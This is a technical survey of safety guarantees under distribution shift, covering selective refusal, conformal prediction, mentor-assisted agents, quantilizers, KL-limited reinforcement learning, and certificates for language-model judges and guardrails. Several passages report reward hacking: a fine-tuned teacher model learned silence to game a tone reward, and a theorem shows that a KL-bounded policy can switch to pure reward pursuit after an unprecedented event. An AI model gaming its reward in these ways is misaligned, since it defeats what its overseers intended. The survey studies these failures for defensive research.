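*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies a classifier that may refuse to answer. It learns from n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, where Q can be any distribution. The paper bounds both the share of inputs from Q that the classifier answers wrongly and the share of inputs from P that it refuses. No method can give a similar bound on refusals under Q, because for some Q the classifier should refuse nearly every input.

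Their algorithm, Rejectron, works in three steps:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples in the ordinary way.
2. Search the class for a classifier c that agrees with h on every source example and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining target inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the target inputs, refuse every input on which c and h differ and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

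Here the classifier c selects the inputs to refuse. Rosenfeld and Garg later used the same kind of critic to estimate errors.

The proof assumes that the correct rule is the same under P and Q and belongs to the class. Since h makes no errors on the source examples, it agrees with the correct rule on all of them. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the target inputs it still answers, the correct rule would meet the conditions for c, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm never refuses its own source examples, and a VC argument shows that it therefore rarely refuses new inputs from P.

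For a class of VC dimension d, the theorem states that with probability 1 − δ the classifier refuses at most a share ε* of inputs from P and answers at most 2ε* of inputs from Q wrongly, where

ε* = √( 8d ln(2n)/n ) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With d = 1,000 and a million inputs of each kind, ε* is 0.34 and the error limit is 0.68. The sampling correction in the HΔH theorem is also 0.68 for these numbers, but that bound adds the divergence and λ to it. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the square-root rate is the best possible in general, so the number of labelled examples must grow like d/ε², whereas d/ε is enough without a shift.

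The drawback is that the classifier refuses some inputs in use, at a rate of at most its refusal rate under P plus TV(P, Q). For example, a classifier that refuses 1% of inputs from P refuses at most 6% of inputs from Q if the total variation is 0.05. If P and Q share no inputs, it may refuse every input from Q. In the Welsh launch, if the source sample contains no Welsh and the class contains a classifier that differs from h only on Welsh prompts, Rejectron refuses all Welsh prompts, which are 5% of traffic. The shift then raises the refusal rate instead of the failure rate, and a developer can count refusals without labels.

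The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption about the correct rule. If the best rule in the class errs on a share η of inputs in both domains, no method can guarantee rates of errors and refusals below the order of √η. For example, if η is one in 10,000, the guarantee can be no better than roughly one in 100. The unlabelled target inputs are also essential, because an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it endlessly and only the target sample reveals the repetition. In an experiment with handwritten letters, a version of the algorithm that had seen only lower-case letters refused mostly capitals.

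### Accepting or rejecting a whole sample

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors in the class, which can take impractically long. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, look for fast algorithms by allowing a cruder kind of refusal. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and either rejects the whole target sample or accepts it and returns a classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier it returns must have error at most ε under Q. If the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, it must also accept with probability at least 1 − δ.

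One example is a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin. Suppose there are two features, P is rotationally symmetric around the origin, and the labelled examples determine the boundary line to within one degree. The label is then uncertain only in two thin wedges, which contain 4/360, or 1.1%, of inputs from P. The learner measures the share of target inputs that fall in the wedges. If it is also about 1%, the learner accepts, and the classifier can be wrong only on those inputs. If it is 30%, the learner rejects. P and Q need not be similar outside the wedges.

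For more complicated classes, Klivans and colleagues compare moments, which are averages of products of features such as x₁x₂ or x₃². The learner rejects if any target moment up to degree k is far from its value under P. Otherwise it fits a degree-k polynomial to the source labels and uses its sign as the prediction. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If enough moments match, a polynomial that fits well under P also fits well under Q. With 100 features, checking every moment up to degree 4 means estimating about 4.6 million averages.

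This gives reasonably fast algorithms for decision trees and for several classes built from linear classifiers. For some other classes, such as convex sets, any algorithm of this kind provably needs time exponential in the number of features, although ordinary learning is much faster.

The method assumes nothing about Q's inputs, but it requires P to have a convenient form, usually a normal distribution or a uniform distribution over bit strings. It may also reject harmless shifts, because the second condition applies only when there is no shift. When no rule in the class is right in both domains, the error limit becomes a constant times λ plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. The content filter whose operator changed its policy would pass the test, because the posts did not change.

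### The right average over any sequence

When the correct answer arrives after each prediction, a system can adjust as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, apply this to the prediction sets of conformal prediction. Let α be the miss rate they want, say 10%, and let α_t be the setting at step t, so that the set contains every answer whose score is within the 1 − α_t quantile of recent scores. After each prediction the setting changes by

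α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045, which widens later sets, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

The proof takes two steps. The setting can never go far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the set contains every answer and cannot miss, and above 1 the set is empty and always misses. The total of all the adjustments is therefore bounded, and dividing it by γT gives

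| average miss rate over T steps − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (γT).

With α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T, so the miss rate may still be as high as 28% after 1,000 predictions and is between 8.2% and 11.8% after 10,000. This bound holds however the inputs and correct answers change, including under concept shift.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the share-price volatility of 12 stocks, with a target of 90% coverage. Its coverage stayed close to 90% over two-year windows for all 12. They displayed four stocks for which a fixed setting clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

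Because the guarantee requires so little, it gives little information about any one prediction. A forecaster that ignores the input and repeats a cycle of returning every possible answer nine times and the empty set once also has a miss rate of exactly 10%. In Wales, a system could miss on every Welsh prompt and on 5.3% of the others and still average 10%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream, and lists several later extensions. The guarantee also requires somebody to supply the correct answer after each step, which for a deployed language model means grading its replies. Adjusting after a miss is too late if a single miss does irreparable damage.

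### Asking a mentor before an irreversible step

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, multiply payoffs across rounds instead of averaging them. In each of T rounds, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. The payoff of a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before, so the product is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. A payoff of 0.9999 in each of 10,000 rounds gives a product of only 0.37, so a small average error doesn't ensure that catastrophe is unlikely. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

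The agent never observes the payoffs, so it learns only from the mentor. To apply what it learns on one input to another, it needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Under this assumption, using the mentor's action for input x′ on a different input x lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case regret approaches 1. Their construction divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into equal sections, and which of two actions is safe is set separately for each section. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. A wrong action adds at most 0.00005 to the risk of failure in any round. But the agent has to guess in at least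 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them, so its chance of getting through all the rounds is about 0.001%, compared with 100% for the mentor.

The positive theorem also limits the complexity of the mentor's policy, which must belong to a known class. In one version, the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure than VC dimension, and an adversary may choose the order of the inputs. The other version requires only finite VC dimension, but it again bounds a density ratio, this time between each input's distribution and a uniform distribution rather than the test distribution.

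The algorithm mostly follows a standard online learning method, which keeps the number of wrong actions low. Before acting, it checks how far the current input is from the nearest one on which the mentor took the same action, and it asks the mentor for help when the distance is too large. This limits the loss from each mistake. With one feature and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm makes about 100 mistakes that each add at most 0.0001 × L to the regret. The total regret is about 0.01 × L, and the algorithm asks for help about 100,000 times.

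With n features, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 features, halving the regret takes about 10⁶⁰ times as many rounds, and the formula allows about 966,000 questions in a million rounds. The guarantee also only compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can be just as careless.

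Later work has weakened some of the conditions. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarises a 2025 theorem for tasks in which actions permanently change the situations that follow. The agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking for help both go to zero, which is a weaker guarantee than the total probability of catastrophe going to zero. The theorem requires the agent to compute the distances between situations exactly, which Plaut calls unrealistic.

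Plaut also summarises a 2026 theorem by Liaw and Plaut that doesn't require a mentor. The agent can always choose a safe fallback with zero reward, and it explores outward from familiar situations, stopping where acting turns out to be harmful. The proof requires that rewards change gradually with the distance between situations, and that the situations the agent meets in use are drawn independently from one distribution.

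Experiments suggest that recognising an unfamiliar situation is the hard part. One experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end during training and somewhere random afterwards. A trained agent runs past the coin to the right-hand wall. Plaut reports that several established detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. One of the two best methods ignored what the agent saw and asked with a fixed probability at each step, so the agent was more likely to have asked the longer a level lasted. This worked partly because running to the wall does no harm in this game.

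A 2025 study by Bonagiri and colleagues gave 12 language models added prompt instructions on when to quit a risky task. An automated judge scored the models on 144 simulated tasks. With the instructions, their safety score rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and their helpfulness score fell by 0.03. The study did not test a general instruction to be careful for comparison, so the gain may not come from the option to quit.

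### Imitating only where plausible models agree

An agent can decide when to ask for help based on distance or on disagreement between hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use disagreement to design an agent that imitates a human demonstrator in a world that never resets. The agent starts with possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights as it watches. At each step it keeps the most plausible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The remaining probability is its chance of asking for help.

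Suppose two models remain plausible for handling a customer's complaint:

| | Reply | Pass to a manager | Delete the account | Ask the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| The imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

If either model is the true demonstrator, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action on its own. Including the cases where it asks for help, no action is more than 1.3 times as likely as under the demonstrator. This kind of inequality implies that an event that would be unlikely if the demonstrator acted throughout also has a limited probability under the imitator. The probability of asking falls towards zero over time.

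The agent was tested on an invented travel agency with about half a million possible demonstrators. In roughly 12,000 client requests, it asked for help about 490 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

The proofs assume nothing about the environment, but they require the true demonstrator to be on the list of candidate models. The list may be infinite, for example all programs that run in a limited time. If the true demonstrator is missing, all the plausible models can agree on an action that the demonstrator would never take, and the agent then takes it without asking. A long list also makes the calculation impractical.

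### Quantilizers

A designer who wants more than imitation can still limit how far a system departs from trusted behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed one way to do this, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, summarised the paper in *New paper* (2015). Let P be a trusted distribution over plans, such as those a person might carry out. The quantilizer ranks the plans by how well they achieve its given goal and draws at random, in proportion to P, from the best fraction q of them (the top 1% if q = 0.01).

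The safety guarantee has a short proof. Let Q be the quantilizer's distribution and c(a) ≥ 0 the harm that plan a does. Any plan within the top fraction has its probability divided by q, and any other plan has probability 0. A plan on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows is also at most P(a)/q. So Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every plan, and

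E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a) c(a) = E_P[c]/q.

This is the worst case under a density ratio cap of M = 1/q, but here the designer enforces the cap rather than assuming it. Nobody needs to know which plans are harmful. Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

Suppose a plan drawn from the trusted distribution P has a one-in-a-million chance of being catastrophic. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then chooses a catastrophic plan with probability at most one in 10,000. The same bound holds for drawing 100 plans from P and carrying out the best, since the chosen plan can be catastrophic only if at least one of the 100 is.

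The limit weakens if the system quantilizes each step of a plan separately. Each step can then become up to 100 times as likely, so a sequence of k steps can become up to 100^k times as likely. If the catastrophe requires three particular steps in a row, each with a base probability of 1%, and each scores highest, the quantilizer takes all three with certainty.

| How the quantilizer with q = 0.01 is applied | Harm under P | Limit under Q |
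|---|---|---|
| Once, to a whole plan | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| To each of two steps | 1 in a million for both together | 1 in 100 |
| To each of three steps | 1 in a million for all together | 1 |
| To each of 1,000 steps | 1 in a million at every step, whatever came before | about 1 in 10 |

In the last row, the probability of harm under P is about one in 1,000 over the whole plan, so the factor remains about 100. The factors multiply only when the harm requires a combination of unusual steps.

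To keep the overall factor at 100, the designer must raise q as the number of steps grows. For three steps, q has to be 0.215 each time. For 1,000 steps, it has to be 0.995, which leaves the system almost no room to improve on P at each step. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions and gives a fast algorithm, assuming the costs are independent.

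Carey points out that the guarantee also depends on hidden benefits not cancelling out harms. If the people who supply the trusted plans care about things the stated goal omits, some plans may do unmeasured good and others unmeasured harm, and the average can look fine. Quantilization draws from the top fraction of plans, so it can keep the harmful ones and drop the good ones. If the hidden benefits have no limit, quantilization has no guarantee.

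In Carey's experiments on three simulated tasks with a deliberately flawed goal, quantilizers did better than systems that maximised the goal. They clearly beat plain imitation on only one task, a hopping robot with q = 0.01, where the guarantee did not apply. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated true quantilizers.

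### A KL limit on a learned policy

Developers of language models have more often used a KL limit. They first train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail to prevent behaviour that no trusted person would show.

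Even with a perfectly trusted base, a KL limit gives much weaker protection than a ratio cap. Let the base policy cause a catastrophe with probability one in a million. The two-coin formula for KL gives the highest probability that each limit allows:

| Limit on the policy | Highest probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 100 | 0.0001 |
| KL at most 4.6 | 0.38 |
| KL at most 10 | 0.76 |
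| KL of 13.8 or more | 1 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or about 4.6, from its base distribution. A policy constrained only by a KL limit of 4.6 can use all of that divergence to make a catastrophe more likely.

Cohen and colleagues address the further problem that the base model only imitates the trusted person. Training makes KL(trusted‖base) small and the limit keeps KL(policy‖base) small, but KL(policy‖trusted) can still be infinite because KL has no triangle inequality. This happens if the policy takes an action that the trusted person never would, and that the base model gives a tiny probability because it can't rule it out.

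Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, there is a second one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the person will pursue the reward. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the second hypothesis has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Data from before the event can't distinguish them, because their predictions have been identical. A policy that makes the same switch therefore adds at most Δ ln 2 to its KL divergence from the imitator, however long it then pursues the reward. More training data hardly helps, because it only makes the simplest unprecedented event slightly longer to describe.

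Code for such a switch would probably take hundreds of bits or more, so the theorem applies to large budgets. Budgets of that size build up easily, since a budget of 0.01 per word piece adds up to 1,000 over 100,000 word pieces.

Cohen and colleagues used much smaller budgets in their experiment. They fine-tuned Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher in a chat and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. They limited the total KL for a conversation of 256 word pieces to 10 in some runs and 20 in others. With the larger budget, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the scoring model rated as neutral, earning the teacher half the maximum reward. Most of the KL came from the first few replies, and silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget. An automated judge rated the unmodified model's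 teaching better than the fine-tuned model's in 85% of comparisons at the smaller budget and 89% at the larger.

The result supports the claim that a policy can adopt a simple, unhuman pattern while diverging little from its base policy. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not confirm the theorem, because the silence was simple for reasons other than being the best policy for the reward, and real language models are far from the idealised imitator. They also show that limiting total variation would be worse, because the only actions whose probability then rises are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the base policy is the trusted person's own.

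"RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proposes measuring KL from the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. As long as the true demonstrator is among the imitator's plausible models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy within a KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrator. The paper describes this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The policy has to ask for help when the models disagree, and nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Even with such an imitator, the KL limit would completely rule out only what the demonstrator would never do. If the demonstrator causes a catastrophe one time in a million, a KL budget of 10 nats would still allow the policy to cause it with probability 0.76.

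## What has been certified about language models, and for which distribution

The guarantees based on mentors, imitators and trusted policies are mostly theorems about idealised agents. The certificates and forecasts below, from 2025 and 2026, are numbers computed for actual language models and for the classifiers that check their output. None of them includes an allowance for shift, so each holds only for the distribution that produced its sample, which in the narrowest case is a single prompt.

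### One prompt and its possible answers

A language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer at random from a list of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer many times and then a harmful one. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the probability p of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, where only the model's sampling is random. A checker, which may be a list of forbidden words, another model or a person, decides which answers are harmful.

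Their upper limit is the top of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a 1934 method for estimating a proportion from n independent trials. At 95% confidence, the upper end is the harmful-answer rate p at which the chance of seeing the observed number of harmful answers or fewer is 2.5%. The lower end is the rate at which the chance of seeing that number or more is 2.5%. One harmful answer in 100 gives an interval from 0.00025 to 0.054. With no harmful answers, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 0.0012 for 3,000 answers. That is slightly above the one-sided limit of 0.001 because the interval splits the 5% between its two ends.

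The published limits are much looser, between 0.038 and 0.284, because each test used at most 1,000 tokens, which by the formula allowed only about 11 to 95 answers. More answers would lower the limit, but the lower end stays at zero until a harmful answer appears, which may take millions of answers for a well-trained model.

Nazeri and colleagues therefore compute a second lower bound that does not depend on chance. All possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds one token, with a probability given by the model. Suppose an answer begins with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05, and the checker already marks this beginning as harmful. They count every continuation of a harmful beginning as harmful, so this branch contributes 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001 to p. The sum over the harmful branches found so far is a lower bound on p, since unexplored branches can only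 add to it. The bound needs no confidence level, because exploring the wrong part of the tree can make it lower but not false.

The largest lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer in the four experiments was 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, for a prompt asking for criminal advice. The upper bound for the same prompt and settings was 0.10, so the true probability lies between about one in 750,000 and one in ten. Even at the lower bound, if users sent that prompt a million times, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 74%.

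These bounds hold for one prompt, one model and one set of sampling settings. For one prompt, sampling found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, where the choice of token is more random. Any other prompt, even a rewording, lies outside the support of P. The bounds also depend on the checker. In three of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained one of three listed terms, so those bounds concern the terms and not harm in general.

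Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions over prompts to future work and cite *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), which discusses that extension. That paper estimates how often a model gives rare harmful answers by importance sampling from unsafe versions of the model, which takes fewer draws because harmful answers are common in the sample. Nazeri and colleagues classify the results as empirical estimates without a guarantee of accuracy.

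### A judge and the traffic it was certified on

A certificate can also cover a whole distribution of prompts if it concerns a simpler question. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify judges, which are language models that label another model's replies as safe or unsafe. They bound the judge's error rate on prompt-reply pairs, where the prompt comes from a fixed distribution and the reply from a fixed generator.

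Normally a developer needs fresh data to certify a model, because the model may have memorised its training examples. PAC-Bayes bounds allow the same data for both purposes by charging for complexity. The developer starts with an existing judge, fixed in advance, trains a small adaptation of it and compresses the adaptation into a string of L bits. There are few short strings, so a judge with a short description is unlikely to fit the data by chance. With n labelled pairs and confidence 1 − δ, the bound amounts to

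KL(measured error ‖ true error) ≤ [ L′ ln 2 + ln( (2 + √(2n))/δ ) ] / n,

where L′ is L plus a few bits that encode the length. The left side is the two-coin KL divergence that also gave the worst failure rate within a KL radius, but here the right side allows only for sampling error.

The smallest adaptation that Lamb and colleagues describe takes 80 bits, which makes L′ equal to 91. With 792 labelled pairs and 95% confidence, the right side is 0.088, so a measured error of 10% gives a certified upper bound of about 27%. With 300,567 pairs, the right side is 0.00024, and the bound is less than one percentage point above the measured error.

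On that larger dataset, BeaverTails, the best certificates for five judges ranged from 0.169 to 0.226. Nearly all of this is error the judges actually make, so more data would hardly lower it. Certificates for LoRA, the usual way of adapting a model, were uninformative on all four datasets, because LoRA adaptations took between 0.8 and 28 million bits on BeaverTails alone. The compact adaptations were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points less accurate than LoRA there.

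A judge with an overall error rate of 0.169 can still be useless. If 5% of a product's replies are harmful, a judge that approves every reply has an error rate of only 0.05 but catches none of the harmful ones.

Lamb and colleagues' certificate assumes that the generator's weights, sampling settings, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and prompt distribution all stay the same. They treat a change to any of these as distribution shift, which the certificate does not cover. The prompts may be hostile, and one of the four datasets consists of attempts to get round safety training, but the certificate covers future attempts only if they come from the same distribution as the certified ones. After a change, the developer can keep the judge and recompute the certificate with one pass over labelled pairs from the new distribution, Q.

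### Forecasting the worst of many queries

For rare failures, a certificate from a clean test requires roughly as many queries as the deployment will have. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each test query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and extrapolate from these values. A query that produced no harmful answer in a handful of tries may still have a p of 0.001, and such differences in p make a forecast possible.

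They convert p into a score,

ψ = −ln( −ln p ),

and assume that at the high end the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, supports this shape for many distributions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. On this line, −ln p for the worst of n queries shrinks as a power of n.

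Suppose the fitted line gives p = 0.0003 for the worst of 100 queries and p = 0.018 for the worst of 1,000. This tenfold increase in queries halves −ln p from about 8 to 4. Each further tenfold increase halves it again, so the forecast is p = 0.14 for 10,000 queries and 0.37 for 100,000.

In the main test, Jones and colleagues asked four Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment were off by a factor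 of about 20.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A 95% certificate would be too low at most 5% of the time. They give no confidence limits and list uncertainty estimates as future work.

Their method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens otherwise. They hope past traffic will represent future traffic for many risks, but note that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it.

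Even without a shift, the line can miss a separate group of bad queries. In the Welsh example, a test of 1,000 prompts from P would usually contain no Welsh. The ten highest scores would then all come from other prompts, so extending the line through them would give no information about the ten or so Welsh prompts in a deployment of 100,000.

### Certifying a gate

A developer can use a filter that releases only answers with a high confidence score, and certify those rather than every answer. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study how much data this takes. Their certificate gives an upper limit on the error rate among the answers that pass, separately for each group of requests, with a stated probability that all the limits hold at once.

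Certifying 90% precision at 95% confidence takes 29 answers that pass the gate, all of them correct. Real gates let some errors through, and at a true error rate of 5% the developer needs 179 answers for an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate, or 450 in each group if there are fifty groups. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the 10% limit, the developer needs 13,407 in each of the fifty groups.

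In one of their tests, the language model Qwen2.5-14B chose which software tool to call and with what inputs. About 83% of its calls were correct. With a single gate, they could certify 70% precision for all calls, 80% precision for 79% of them, and 90% precision for only 17%. The results cover only single calls that resemble the benchmark's, not long tasks.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar layer to summaries of medical records. A judge model flags sentences in the summary that the record doesn't support, and important sentences in the record that the summary omits. The method sets its flagging thresholds using labelled documents. It guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the expected share of omissions left unflagged is at most 15%. For unsupported sentences, it guarantees that the chance of a summary containing an unflagged one is at most 15% on average over calibration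 samples.

A clinician still has to read what the system flags. On the three datasets with the longest records, the system had to flag 62% to 72% of sentences to meet the omission target. Flagging every sentence would meet any omission target, just as a prediction set containing every possible answer always includes the correct one.

### When the mix of requests changes

Some of these studies also changed the distribution deliberately. Priye and colleagues used classifiers that sort short user requests by purpose, not chat models. In their evaluation data, 6.25% of requests were out of scope, meaning they fitted none of the purposes. The share is 18.18% in the dataset's official test set, so even a standard benchmark contains this kind of shift.

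When they raised the share to 30%, the precision of the old gate fell to 0.753. Their default target was 0.90. This is a label shift with a known density ratio, 4.8 for out-of-scope requests and 0.75 for the others, so reweighting should correct it. They did this by rejection sampling, which discards calibration examples at random until the remaining ones have the new proportions. At these ratios it would keep only about a fifth of the examples. Precision recovered, but the gate then answered fewer than half of the requests:

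| Change | Response | Precision | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Exact ratios | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| 30% out of scope | Ratios estimated with a domain classifier | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| Correct answers changed, severity 5% | New labels from the changed traffic | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| Correct answers changed, severity 10% | New labels from the changed traffic | none certified | 0 |

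With estimated ratios, the gate answered more requests but missed the target. A developer without the correct labels would see only that it answered more.

### When the correct answers change

The inputs do not change in the last two rows of the table. Priye and colleagues took requests that the classifier had answered correctly with high confidence and turned a fraction of those answers into errors. Every density ratio is then 1, so reweighting does nothing, as with the content filter whose operator reversed its policy. New labels helped at a severity of 5%, but coverage fell by about half. At 10%, the procedure never found a gate it could certify.

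Someone has to notice the shift before collecting new labels. Their monitor requested labels for 5% of the traffic and checked two warning signals at 40 points. Within 2,000 probes, it caught only 11.3% of shifts of 2.5% severity. If each probe is one request, the monitor had about 100 labels, and the shift would add only two or three errors among them. Adaptive conformal inference would respond to such a shift without a separate alarm, but it needs the correct answer after every prediction.

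The medical study contains a milder example, in which the documents stay the same but the labeller changes. Bedi and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on GPT-5's labels, then compared the resulting flags with the judgements of two clinicians. On notes from doctor–patient conversations, the share of omissions left unflagged was 3.3% by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by the other's, the last of which exceeds the 15% limit. The figures are rough because there were only 15 documents, but they suggest that even a valid certificate can depend on whose labels the developer used.

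### Thresholds moved between kinds of documents

Bedi and colleagues also applied the omission thresholds from each of their five datasets to the other four. The datasets range from short X-ray reports to long hospital records and scientific articles. In 19 of the 20 transfers, the share of omissions left unflagged was at most 15%. It was 15.5% when they applied thresholds from one hospital's discharge summaries to summaries of hospital stays in another dataset, compared with 10.3% using that dataset's own thresholds.

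This result is better than the theory guarantees, because the formal guarantee doesn't apply to any of the transfers. A threshold that must meet its limit with 95% confidence usually has an error rate well below that limit, and on their own data the five thresholds left only 2% to 10% of omissions unflagged. That margin offset most of the effect of the shift, but its size depended on the particular data. Bedi and colleagues recommend recalibrating for each new setting.

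A shift in document length caused a clearer failure. Calibrating the check for unsupported sentences on shorter discharge summaries and testing it on longer ones left an unflagged error in 17.5% of summaries, compared with 12.7% for a random split. Longer summaries have more sentences that can be wrong, and the limit applies to the whole document. When calibrated on long documents and tested on short ones, the check stayed within the limit on all five datasets.

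After recalibration for three other summarization models on two of the datasets, both guarantees still held, but the system had to flag 37% to 62% of summary sentences, up from about 14%. The study does not report how the old thresholds would have performed with the new models.

### Detecting a shift from unlabelled traffic

When labels are scarce, a developer can still monitor the inputs. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored four classifiers that score prompts as safe or unsafe. The monitor compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. It raises an alarm when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, exceeds a threshold set on streams without a shift.

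Each of 800 simulated streams switched from harmless prompts to one of five other kinds of text, such as paraphrased harmful requests or prompts in mixed languages. The monitor detected the change correctly in 86.8% of streams, with an average delay of about 40 prompts when it compared 100 scores at a time. It raised an alarm in every stream, but the other 13.2% count as failures because the alarm came before the change or because a matching stream without a change also set it off.

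The test was easier than real monitoring because most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were not, so the scores changed sharply. Leong points out that the test measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a fall in accuracy.

After an alarm, the system tried to repair its prediction sets, which were meant to contain the correct label 90% of the time. It used a version of Tibshirani and colleagues' weighting method, with weights from a domain classifier. The weights were useless for three of the four safety classifiers. The domain classifier worked on embeddings with 768 to 4,096 coordinates and only a few hundred examples, and it separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. Every calibration example therefore received the same minimum weight of 0.1, which is equivalent to no weighting.

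The usual diagnostic, estimated effective sample size, did not reveal the problem. It was 300, the best possible value, because all 300 calibration examples had equal weight. For one of the three classifiers, Leong also trained the domain classifier to distinguish two random subsets of the same harmless data, with 300 and 200 prompts. The domain classifier overfit, with 94% accuracy on its training examples and no better than chance on others.

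On prompts that people had written to get around safety training, reducing the embeddings to 32 coordinates before estimating the weights raised the share of prediction sets that contained the correct label from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard and from 0.690 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma. With 128 coordinates, the weights collapsed again for both models. Leong did not repeat the measurement for the other kinds of shift. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the shift was not purely a covariate shift and the theorem behind the weights did not apply.

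Ordinary variety in traffic also caused problems. Leong ran one classifier's monitor on a mixture of harmless prompts from five sources, including general questions, computer code and creative writing, and false alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4% of streams. Recalibrating on representative traffic reduces them, but this requires the developer to know what representative traffic looks like.

Small shifts take longer to find. In a simulation with 5,000 prompts per stream, the monitor reached 80% detection only when at least 20% of the prompts were of the new kind. The launch in Wales changes about 5% of prompts. A method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% change after about 930 prompts. The simulation drew its scores from a bell curve and started every detector at the moment of the change. Leong recommends testing CUSUM on mixed traffic before relying on it.

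## Whether the conditions hold for a general-purpose AI model

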